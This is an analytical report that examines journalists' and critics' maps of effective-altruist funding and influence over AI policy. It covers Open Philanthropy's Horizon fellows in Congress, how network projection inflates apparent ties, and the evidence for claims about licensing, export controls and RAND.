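# Maps of effective-altruist influence over AI policy: what they got right and where they overreached

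## Effective altruism, its AI funders, and how influence maps are made

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began around 2009 and uses evidence and reasoning to decide how time and money can do the most good. Some of its followers concluded that advanced artificial intelligence might do irreversible harm, and donors close to the movement paid for much of the early work on preventing that harm. Since 2023, journalists, activists and officials have published accounts of the grants, jobs, shareholdings and marriages that connect these people to governments and AI companies. Each of these accounts, whether an article, a table or a diagram, is an influence map, in which the author lists ties and infers power from them.

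The mapmakers have different politics. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials accuse the movement of trying to hold back American AI, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, places groups with EA links in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint. The two camps can interpret the same fact, such as an AI company employing an effective altruist, as either the movement infiltrating the industry or the industry capturing the movement.

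### The movement and its neighbours

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The name "effective altruism" dates from 2012, when people from Giving What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (Giving What We Can, *What is effective altruism?*).

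The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes a search for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. AI alignment (getting AI systems to further human values) is one of its five examples, alongside pandemics, basic medical care in poor countries, factory farming, and better decision-making by institutions. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published by eNCA as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health has drawn "much more money than AI" for many years.

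Defenders say the turn to AI followed from the method. If machines came to match people at every task, the consequences would be enormous, and hardly anyone in the early 2010s worked on making such machines safe, so one more researcher might make a large difference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this argument to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Critics describe the turn less kindly. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* presents charity for the global poor as the marketing and AI doom as what recruits end up with. That is partly right about where attention went, but it describes the charity poorly, since by the movement's own count its followers have helped pay for 500 million malaria nets.

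Mapmakers often count several groups close to effective altruism as part of it. Longtermists, for example, hold that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. This gives them a powerful reason to care about existential risk, because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many effective altruists are longtermists, but many are not. People can also fear AI without being longtermists, since someone who expects dangerous systems within ten years can worry about people already alive.

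The rationalist community is a looser group that formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong. Its members share an interest in reasoning well. Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI before effective altruism had a name. The two communities overlap heavily in the San Francisco Bay Area, but being a rationalist does not require giving to charity.

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. AI ethics centres on present harms such as bias, surveillance and lost privacy. Both took organised form from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and the two fields have been at odds. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the dispute. Ethics researchers object that a focus on remote catastrophes draws money and attention away from people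 already harmed by algorithms, while engineers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. The same paper credits effective altruism with heavy influence on the direction of AI safety, which is fair for the early years. More recently the field has been outgrowing the movement, so much so that MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, felt he had to answer people who see effective altruism as a legacy movement about to fade.

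Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Forlini writes that many effective altruists went to work at them because they believed the technology was both promising and dangerous. Anthropic is hard to place on an influence map. Time magazine found deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, but according to Scribner, neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, his sister Daniela, has identified as an effective altruist. AFP describes Dario Amodei as a figure of the movement's early days who now keeps his distance, and notes that Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA proponent who works at Anthropic. Allies of President Trump have nonetheless tried to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*.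 Anthropic also has customers and shareholders, and so has motives unrelated to altruism, which a map misses if it simply files the company under the movement.

### Who pays

The largest funder on the maps is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving finds and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped the couple give over $4 billion and that its AI safety work began in 2015. The $4 billion covers everything from malaria vaccine trials to housing reform, so it does not measure spending on AI.

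The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended funding. The recipients include the Centre for Effective Altruism ($117,000) and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities ($548,000), but also a technology centre at the RAND Corporation, an old American defence think tank ($1.02 million), and a responsible-AI lab at Cornell University ($170,000). Two of the twelve people who evaluated the applications, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, have studied the rift between AI safety and AI ethics.

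The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded in 2014, makes grants and campaigns in its own name. In March 2023 it organised an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Most of its wealth came from a gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the most persistent of the people who map this money, values the gift at $665 million in a post preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*.

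The FTX Future Fund, the shortest-lived of these funders, opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Its staff resigned that November as the exchange collapsed. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Fortune (2025) repeated Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion and named four donors, Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. That list is already becoming outdated. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) counts employees of the frontier labs and the OpenAI Foundation among the field's funders, and suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend on AI.

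### How to draw a map

A map of effective-altruist influence depends heavily on whom the mapmaker includes. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, anyone who applies the movement's principles is taking part, whatever cause they choose and however little they give. That definition is too broad to serve as a boundary. One author might count only people who call themselves effective altruists, which would exclude Dario Amodei. Another might count everyone who ever took a grant from a donor with EA sympathies, and so include the Cornell lab. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres drew a far wider boundary, around seven ideologies that they call TESCREAL.

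The mapmaker next decides what counts as a tie, meaning a checkable link between two people or organizations, such as a grant, a board seat, a past job, or a salary like those paid to the congressional fellows Brendan Bordelon of Politico described in 2023. Ties vary widely in weight. In Tallinn's 2025 round, the recommended grants included $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and $15,950 for the Millennium Project, but on most diagrams both would appear as lines of the same thickness.

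The way a map is drawn can add connections that aren't in the funding records. If one donor funds 20 groups, the records contain 20 ties, each between the donor and a group. If the map leaves out the donor and instead links every two groups that share one, each group is linked to the other 19. Counting each link once gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links, even if none of the groups have ever spoken to each other.

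Network scientists call this step projection. In *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs*, Latapy, Magnien and Del Vecchio give the general rule that a node with *d* ties produces *d*(*d* − 1)/2 links, so the count grows roughly with the square of the number of grants. Forty groups would give 780 links. Tallinn's 2025 list has 88 entries, and if each were a separate group, his giving that year would produce 3,828 links. In a film database that Latapy and colleagues examined, about 1.5 million ties between actors and films became 15 million links between actors.

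Projection also produces tight clusters, which readers naturally take for people working together. *Triadic closure in two-mode networks* (2010) uses the example of company directors, where projection links every member of a board to every other member. This is harmless for directors, who do meet, but grantees of one foundation may not. Latapy and colleagues also point out that even a network built at random shows heavy clustering once projected, so a dense cluster on a projected map is not evidence of anything until its author has compared it with the clustering expected by chance.

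The donors also cannot be recovered once they are removed from the diagram. *Bi-clique Communities* (2007) gives three different networks that all project to the same diagram. For grants, this means that four groups with one common donor look the same as four groups where three share a donor and each remaining pair has a separate donor. The difference matters for judging who holds power over whom. Keeping the donors on the diagram solves the problem, and giving less weight to links through donors with many grantees partly solves it.

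Roytburg and Miller took more care in mapping AI safety and AI ethics research. They began with 102,329 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442, filtering first with published keyword lists and then with a language model. Each tie on their map connects people who wrote a paper together, and 83.1% of these ties stayed within one field. To check whether chance could explain this, they reshuffled the labels 1,000 times and rewired the network 1,000 times, and neither test gave the same result. The finding still depends on the inclusion rule, which readers can see and dispute. The study counted 51% of the authors in the network as "mixed" because their work contained keywords from both lists, and a stricter or looser sorting would change the 83.1% figure.

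### From a tie to a plan

People who publish influence maps usually want to show more than a list of links. There are five separate claims between "these two are connected" and "these groups are acting together", and each needs its own evidence.

1. A tie exists. A grant database, tax return, employment record or company filing can settle this.
2. The person or body belongs to the movement. The best evidence is a statement of their own, a signed pledge, or a post in an organisation that exists to promote effective altruism.
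3. The person or body depends on the tie, in the sense that losing it would do serious harm. This takes accounts: what share of the budget, and whether anyone else would pay.
4. The tie changed a decision. This is influence proper, and it takes a comparison, with an earlier draft, a position held before the money arrived, or similar bodies that had no such tie.
5. Several bodies acted on a plan they had agreed. Here an investigator needs some trace of the agreement: messages, minutes, a shared draft, a participant willing to talk.

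Funding is usually easy to document. Weiss-Blatt could assemble the half-billion-dollar total in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* from the websites of EA organisations and public grant databases. But critics can infer too much from such records. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which is a substantial tie but hardly makes OpenAI an effective-altruist company. Membership is also hard to pin down because people change how they describe themselves. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Critics may reasonably answer that people can drop the label and keep the same beliefs and friends, but they then have to document those beliefs and friendships.

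An organisation can also belong to effective altruism without depending heavily on the movement's big funders. GiveWell is as central to effective altruism as any organisation, yet it reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support at 20% of its operating expenses. It could probably absorb that loss. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Losing that grant would presumably hurt Redwood badly.

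Even heavy dependence on a funder doesn't show that the money changed anyone's decisions, because a foundation can get conclusions it likes by picking researchers who already agree with it. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on paid fellowships for AI journalists, doesn't rule this out. It relies on the maxim that "He who pays for the beat will, given enough time, shape the beat." The maxim is plausible, but the article also makes a better claim, that some stories exist only because a foundation paid for them. If so, the money did change a newsroom's decisions. Researchers could test this by comparing coverage before and after the fellows arrived, or with coverage at newsrooms that had none.

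Influence does not require dependence. A trusted adviser with no money to offer can change a minister's mind. So a mapped group that could survive without a grant has shown that it doesn't depend on the funder, but the funder may still influence it.

Coordination is the most newsworthy claim and the hardest to establish. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, sees an organised group's media strategy behind one researcher's resignation from Anthropic. The rival explanation is that people who hold the same beliefs and read the same forums will react alike to the same news. Evidence that effective altruists meet does not show which explanation is right. They do hold a Meta Coordination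 Forum, and Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covers 25 of its attendees, but the questions concern funding needs and hiring, which are ordinary business for any movement. However, people who agree on a plan in private rarely publish it, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that they did not coordinate.

### The maps by date

- September 2023: Laurie Clarke, Politico
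- October and December 2023: Brendan Bordelon, Politico
- December 2023: Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Techdirt
- April 2024: Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres
- 15 September 2026: Ben Goertzel
- 24 September 2026: Maria Curi and Marc Caputo, Axios, on the campaign by Trump's allies
- 29 October 2026: Justin Wang and a co-author, The Stanford Review
- 19 November 2026: Connor Williams, AI Frontiers

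## Politico's 2023 report on fellows in Congress and federal agencies

In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (13 October 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a little-known nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Bordelon also listed grants and personal ties connecting Open Philanthropy to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics cited in the article feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards remote catastrophes and towards rules that protect those two companies. Nearly all the facts Bordelon listed have proved accurate, but the article has little evidence about whether the network changed what officials decided, as the headline implies.

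### The fellows and who pays for them

A congressional fellow is an expert whom an outside organisation pays to work in a lawmaker's office, usually for a year or two. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for such positions in Congress and federal agencies. According to Politico, Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow, in Richard Blumenthal's office, came directly from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

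The placements are not in doubt, since spokespeople for Heinrich, Young and both committees discussed their fellows with Bordelon. Young's spokesperson said his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking", so Young, one of the three Schumer allies, is a weaker example than he looks.

The first class was similarly mixed. Open Philanthropy (2022) named 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. Open Philanthropy's biographies describe ten as AI fellows and five as working on biosecurity. Three had spent time at institutes that study existential or other extreme long-term risks. Max Katz, who joined Heinrich's office, came from the chipmaker Nvidia. Michael Yang had worked on algorithmic fairness, and Krystal Jackson had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, which Bordelon counted among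 the groups building a rival network.

Bordelon's figure of nearly $3 million for this class is right. The grant was $2,869,940, and it paid for some of the host organisations and for running the programme as well as for the fellows. His statement that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon is also fair, though Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, describes the start differently. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that he had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the fellowship while he ran it independently. He said the plan was always for Open Philanthropy to become one of several funders.

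It is hard to tell how far that has happened. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page in a grants database, lists $30.1 million in grants from tax filings from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%, in a single grant in 2023. Another 59% came through donor-advised funds, which do not have to name the donors whose money they pass on. One of these, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $6.5 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy has made grants through a fund there, and if this was one of them, Moskovitz and Tuna's share would be about 61%. The Maurice Amado Foundation, which the Chronicle named among Horizon's other supporters, gave $25,000.

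Horizon spent $4.2 million in 2023, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Cause IQ's summary of its tax return. The Good Ventures grant alone would have covered nearly three years of spending at that rate, so Horizon probably relied on Moskovitz and Tuna then. Whether it still does depends on whose money is in the donor-advised funds. Horizon accepts no government or corporate money, according to a 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs.

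Bordelon missed better evidence of Horizon's link to the movement. Joan Gass, who co-founded Horizon and now runs it with Zwetsloot, was previously managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to The Org's profile, *Joan Gass*.

Over 90% of fellows have stayed in government or policy work, according to Horizon's own description of the programme in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time. Lisa Einstein, from the first class, became the first chief AI officer of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had hosted her. Horizon also runs short workshops. People who attended in 2025 now work at or with the White House science office and the conservative American Enterprise Institute, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's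 AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Horizon partnered with the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation on the 2026 workshop, and past participants have gone on to that foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship (Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026)).

### Grants and ties to the AI companies

The fellows were a small part of the spending Bordelon described. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, received $55 million from Open Philanthropy ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. CSET's spokesperson confirmed that Open Philanthropy remained its largest donor but said the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers stressed AI's present harms. CSET could hardly have existed in the same form without this $97 million,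 but Bordelon did not test whether it would have reached different conclusions with other funding.

The claim that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017 is equally well supported. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the money supported safety work and was "not an equity investment". The grant gave Open Philanthropy no share in OpenAI's later profits, but it did bring a seat on OpenAI's board, which Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, held until 2021. Bordelon didn't mention that seat, or that Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, was on OpenAI's board when his article appeared. (She lost her seat a month later.) He mentioned instead that Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led an investment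 in Asana in 2016. Both are weaker evidence of Open Philanthropy's access to OpenAI than the ties he omitted.

The ties to Anthropic have changed a good deal since 2023.

| Tie in October 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors | He left the board in 2024 |
| Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors | He stepped down in December 2023 |
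| Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | He left Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic |
| Karnofsky had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | The tie was already in the past |

Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz, who had invested in the company, pledged any returns to philanthropy. Nobody denied the ties, and Open Philanthropy had already published the most personal of them. Its 2017 announcement of the OpenAI grant disclosed that Karnofsky was living with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to his sister. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that it was "all kind of hidden". The 2017 disclosure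 weakens that complaint, though few senators were likely to have seen a note on the foundation's website.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

Bordelon asked two ethics experts about the arrangement, and they objected to different parts of it. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws or brief lawmakers on topics where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to paying the fellows through Horizon, which looked to him like an attempt to mask where they came from. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC funding foreign policy experts through an arm's-length foundation.

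Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to take catastrophic risks seriously, and it was paying people who worked on AI bills. By Stretton's standard that is a conflict of interest, even if no AI company was involved and nobody stood to profit. His argument is much weaker when he describes the fellows as the industry's own people. In the quotation as printed, "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress", the word "industry" is in brackets, which means that Politico supplied it. The fellows were paid by a foundation that had once made a grant to one lab and whose main donor had invested in another. Those ties are worth disclosing, but they do not make the fellows OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff, and there is no evidence that either company paid or chose them.

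Skaggs asked for full disclosure, which is easier to accept and provide. Open Philanthropy had published the first fellows' names, hosts and biographies, and Horizon's website also listed fellows. Both organisations were less open about money. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux", and the public still has to work out Horizon's funding from tax returns.

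Zwetsloot defended the fellowship by saying that it served no particular policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training, then talk to possible hosts, and that Horizon pays once a fellow and a host have chosen each other. Horizon turns away donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. Levine said that even before Horizon had its own legal entity, Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. No evidence has emerged to contradict either man's account of placement. But the rule on donors limits their influence less than it seems to, because a donor who wants Congress to worry about a whole class of risks can get that without asking for any particular bill.

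Both organisations also said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Bordelon had found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that invited applications from people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the effects of technology over the long run. The document also promised "ideological diversity", with no expectation that candidates hold any particular worldview. The two statements are compatible, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and think the risk is small. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the wording.

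Earlier recruitment posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Bordelon did not cite, are blunter. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy* lists "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first among the things the organisers would "largely be looking for". In a question-and-answer session, *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, they said they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared the funder's focus, and gave this as a difference from older fellowships. In *Technology Policy Fellowship*, they explained that the application form asked candidates how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

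So agreement with the funder's priorities was a criterion when the programme began, and the 2023 denials were misleading if they covered its whole history. They may well have been accurate about Horizon's practice by then. Perhaps the programme dropped the criterion as it became more independent of its founder, or perhaps it only stopped putting the criterion in writing. The first class is some evidence that the organisers never applied it strictly, because it included a former organiser for Data for Black Lives and a specialist in algorithmic fairness.

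### Fellows with technology company money

Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other organisations also pay for congressional fellows. Seven weeks later, Politico's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's funding. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies for money. The fellows were in place by October.

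Stretton's complaint, a comparison to big banks paying for staff on the Senate Banking Committee, fits this programme far better, because companies with a direct stake in AI rules were paying part of the salaries. The defence was much the same as Horizon's. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing fellows or offices, and Mundie said good policy requires talking to people who build the technology.

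The two programmes also overlapped. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help launch its AI fellowship, and Heinrich and Rounds both had a fellow from each programme. The grant is a small tie between two bodies that were filling the same gap, but a mapmaker could use it to place AAAS in the effective altruism network or Horizon in the industry's.

Congress's lack of expertise is the best argument for the fellowships. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has not paid for much expertise since. Travis Moore, founder of the fellowship programme TechCongress, told Bordelon that as a congressional aide he once had to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill to him. Without outside fellows, some offices would presumably depend even more on lobbyists. The shortage has lasted. In *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is ...*, Irwin (2026) found that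 as of October 2026 apparently no House member had personal staff working only on AI, though one was about to. But Kevin Kosar, a specialist on Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, warned that fellows don't really fix the problem, because they tend to leave after a year or two and take their knowledge with them.

### Did the fellows change what senators did?

Bordelon had some evidence that the fellows were close to AI policymaking. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that they would be involved in "drafting legislation". Photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the senator's plan to license AI developers. The offices replied that senators make their own decisions, but any office would say that whether or not its fellows had influence. None of this shows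 what the senators would have done without the fellows.

Blumenthal is the most suggestive case, since he had a fellow from OpenAI and supported licensing, a policy that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had asked for. Altman's public testimony is a simpler explanation for that support. He called for licensing in May, before Blumenthal's own subcommittee. Blumenthal's fellow was not in the class of 2022, and the class of 2023 started work that summer, according to a Horizon notice quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The licensing framework followed in September, and its co-author was Josh Hawley, in whose office Bordelon reported no fellow. Blumenthal's fellow may have worked on the details.

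Another test of the fellows' influence is the roadmap for AI policy that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military AI research spending and proposed no licensing regime. If the fellows were there to deliver licensing, they failed in the three offices where Bordelon thought their presence mattered most. They could still have influenced smaller points. For example, the roadmap asked Senate committees to look into the risks of artificial general intelligence. A Horizon fellow, an AAAS fellow, or a senator who had read the news may have contributed to that request, but outsiders can't tell which without the drafts or testimony from the offices.

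### Would licensing favour OpenAI and Anthropic?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and other leaders. Levine disagreed, arguing that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the companies that build them and spare start-ups and independent researchers whose systems are less dangerous.

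Levine and Raji were talking about different competitors. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in testing, security and lawyers, and only developers of the largest models need one. That is 1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, but 20% for a challenger with revenue of $50 million that wants to train an equally large model. A start-up that works with smaller models pays nothing and gains slightly on the leaders, so Levine is right about small start-ups. But Raji is right about the challenger, which is the company that might have taken the leaders' place. The overall effect on competition depends on how expensive the licence is and which models need one, and Blumenthal and Hawley's outline left both largely open. Congress never adopted the outline, so that effect remains a prediction.

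A stronger version of the claim is that the network promoted licensing because it would help the two companies. Some experts with Open Philanthropy funding did promote it, among them Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security and researchers at RAND. But the supposed beneficiaries publicly disagreed about it. Altman wanted licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Politico reported Clark's view much further down the article than Raji's warning. People who think that advanced AI could kill everyone also have an obvious non-commercial reason to want it licensed, and a commercial explanation is convincing only if it accounts for their support better than that reason does.

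### How the story grew

Bordelon accurately described Open Philanthropy as "tied to leading artificial intelligence firms". Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) went further in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. She wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence" and presented the fellowships as "Silicon Valley forces" working on officials from the inside. She then immediately cited the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Bordelon had not reported that any of the five paid for a Horizon fellow, but a reader of the newsletter would naturally take the fellows to be industry-funded. Industry money did fund some fellows in the AAAS programme, which Politico had not yet uncovered.

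Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* went further than Politico. It said Open Philanthropy's money was "laundered" through Horizon, although Open Philanthropy had listed the first grant on its own website. It also claimed that investors were spreading panic about AI to keep small competitors out, a motive Bordelon had only let critics suggest. Its source for this claim was an unnamed "surveillance state insider". It called the replies from Horizon and Open Philanthropy "protests of innocence by apparent perps".

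On the right, the Daily Caller News Foundation presented the story as being about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. Within a short time, the same dozen or so salaries had served as evidence of both corporate capture and a left-wing plot.

Matsakis (2023) was more careful than some others who followed up on Bordelon's article. Her Semafor report, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, published the week after his, also linked most of the new groups to effective altruism, but she asked who paid for each. One received Open Philanthropy money through another think tank. The founder of a second, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was funding it himself, and a third had anonymous donors from technology and finance. She added that such groups might disagree on specifics while belonging to the same broad tradition.

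Politico's own language also grew stronger. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which Politico first published on 30 December 2023, said that "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism had descended on the capital and was "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. The original headline had already made an equally strong claim.

### The Washington Examiner and chip export controls

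In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* echoed Politico's "small army" with "a small army of fellows" and repeated Stretton's quotation about the AI industry, brackets included. It added that Horizon had by then placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as some at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Those placements are hard to reconcile with the picture of a left-wing operation. The Examiner also reported the $11.8 million from Good Ventures, but it presented Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as two supporters, although their money comes mainly from the same couple.

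The Examiner's main new claim concerned export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argued that many effective altruists support the controls because they fear what China might do with powerful AI, and it found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned the subject. One had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles are good evidence that Horizon fellows worked on export controls, but weaker evidence of the movement's influence, since a fellow at that agency could hardly avoid the topic.

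The Examiner also discussed Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. While the fellow was there, his office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's to draft letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. But Banks had already been a prominent China hawk in the House, and the Examiner itself noted that national security hawks support export controls for their own reasons. Because both groups wanted the same policy, the bill is weak evidence that effective altruists were behind it.

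A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. The newspaper found that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon said that its fellows' work was "entirely driven by their host organization".

The export-control story also fits poorly with the one from 2023. In Bordelon's article, critics worried that the fellows would protect large AI companies, whereas Banks's bill would have restricted the sales of Nvidia, one of the largest. American AI developers might have gained from getting chips first, but the Examiner did not make that argument, and it cited Altman's view that American firms had enough chips. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that December.

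## Reports that the network shaped Biden's AI order and Britain's AI taskforce

In December 2023 Bordelon went further than he had in October, reporting that the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. Laurie Clarke had made a similar claim about Britain that September, in an article for Politico's European edition headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". These claims are easier to check than most claims of influence, because both governments published their decisions and RAND had published the policies it wanted.

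### RAND's grants and its advice

RAND runs three research centres for the US Defense Department and one for Homeland Security. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May another $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both grants at his discretion, according to Politico. RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, mostly from government, so it did not depend on the grants, though its work on AI catastrophes may well have depended on them.

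Matheny has ties to unusually many of the mapped organisations. He was the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, and then worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House until June 2022. In September 2023, while running RAND, he became a trustee at Anthropic. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND had reviewed the trusteeship for conflicts of interest and that Matheny had no financial stake. Hiday also said RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings.

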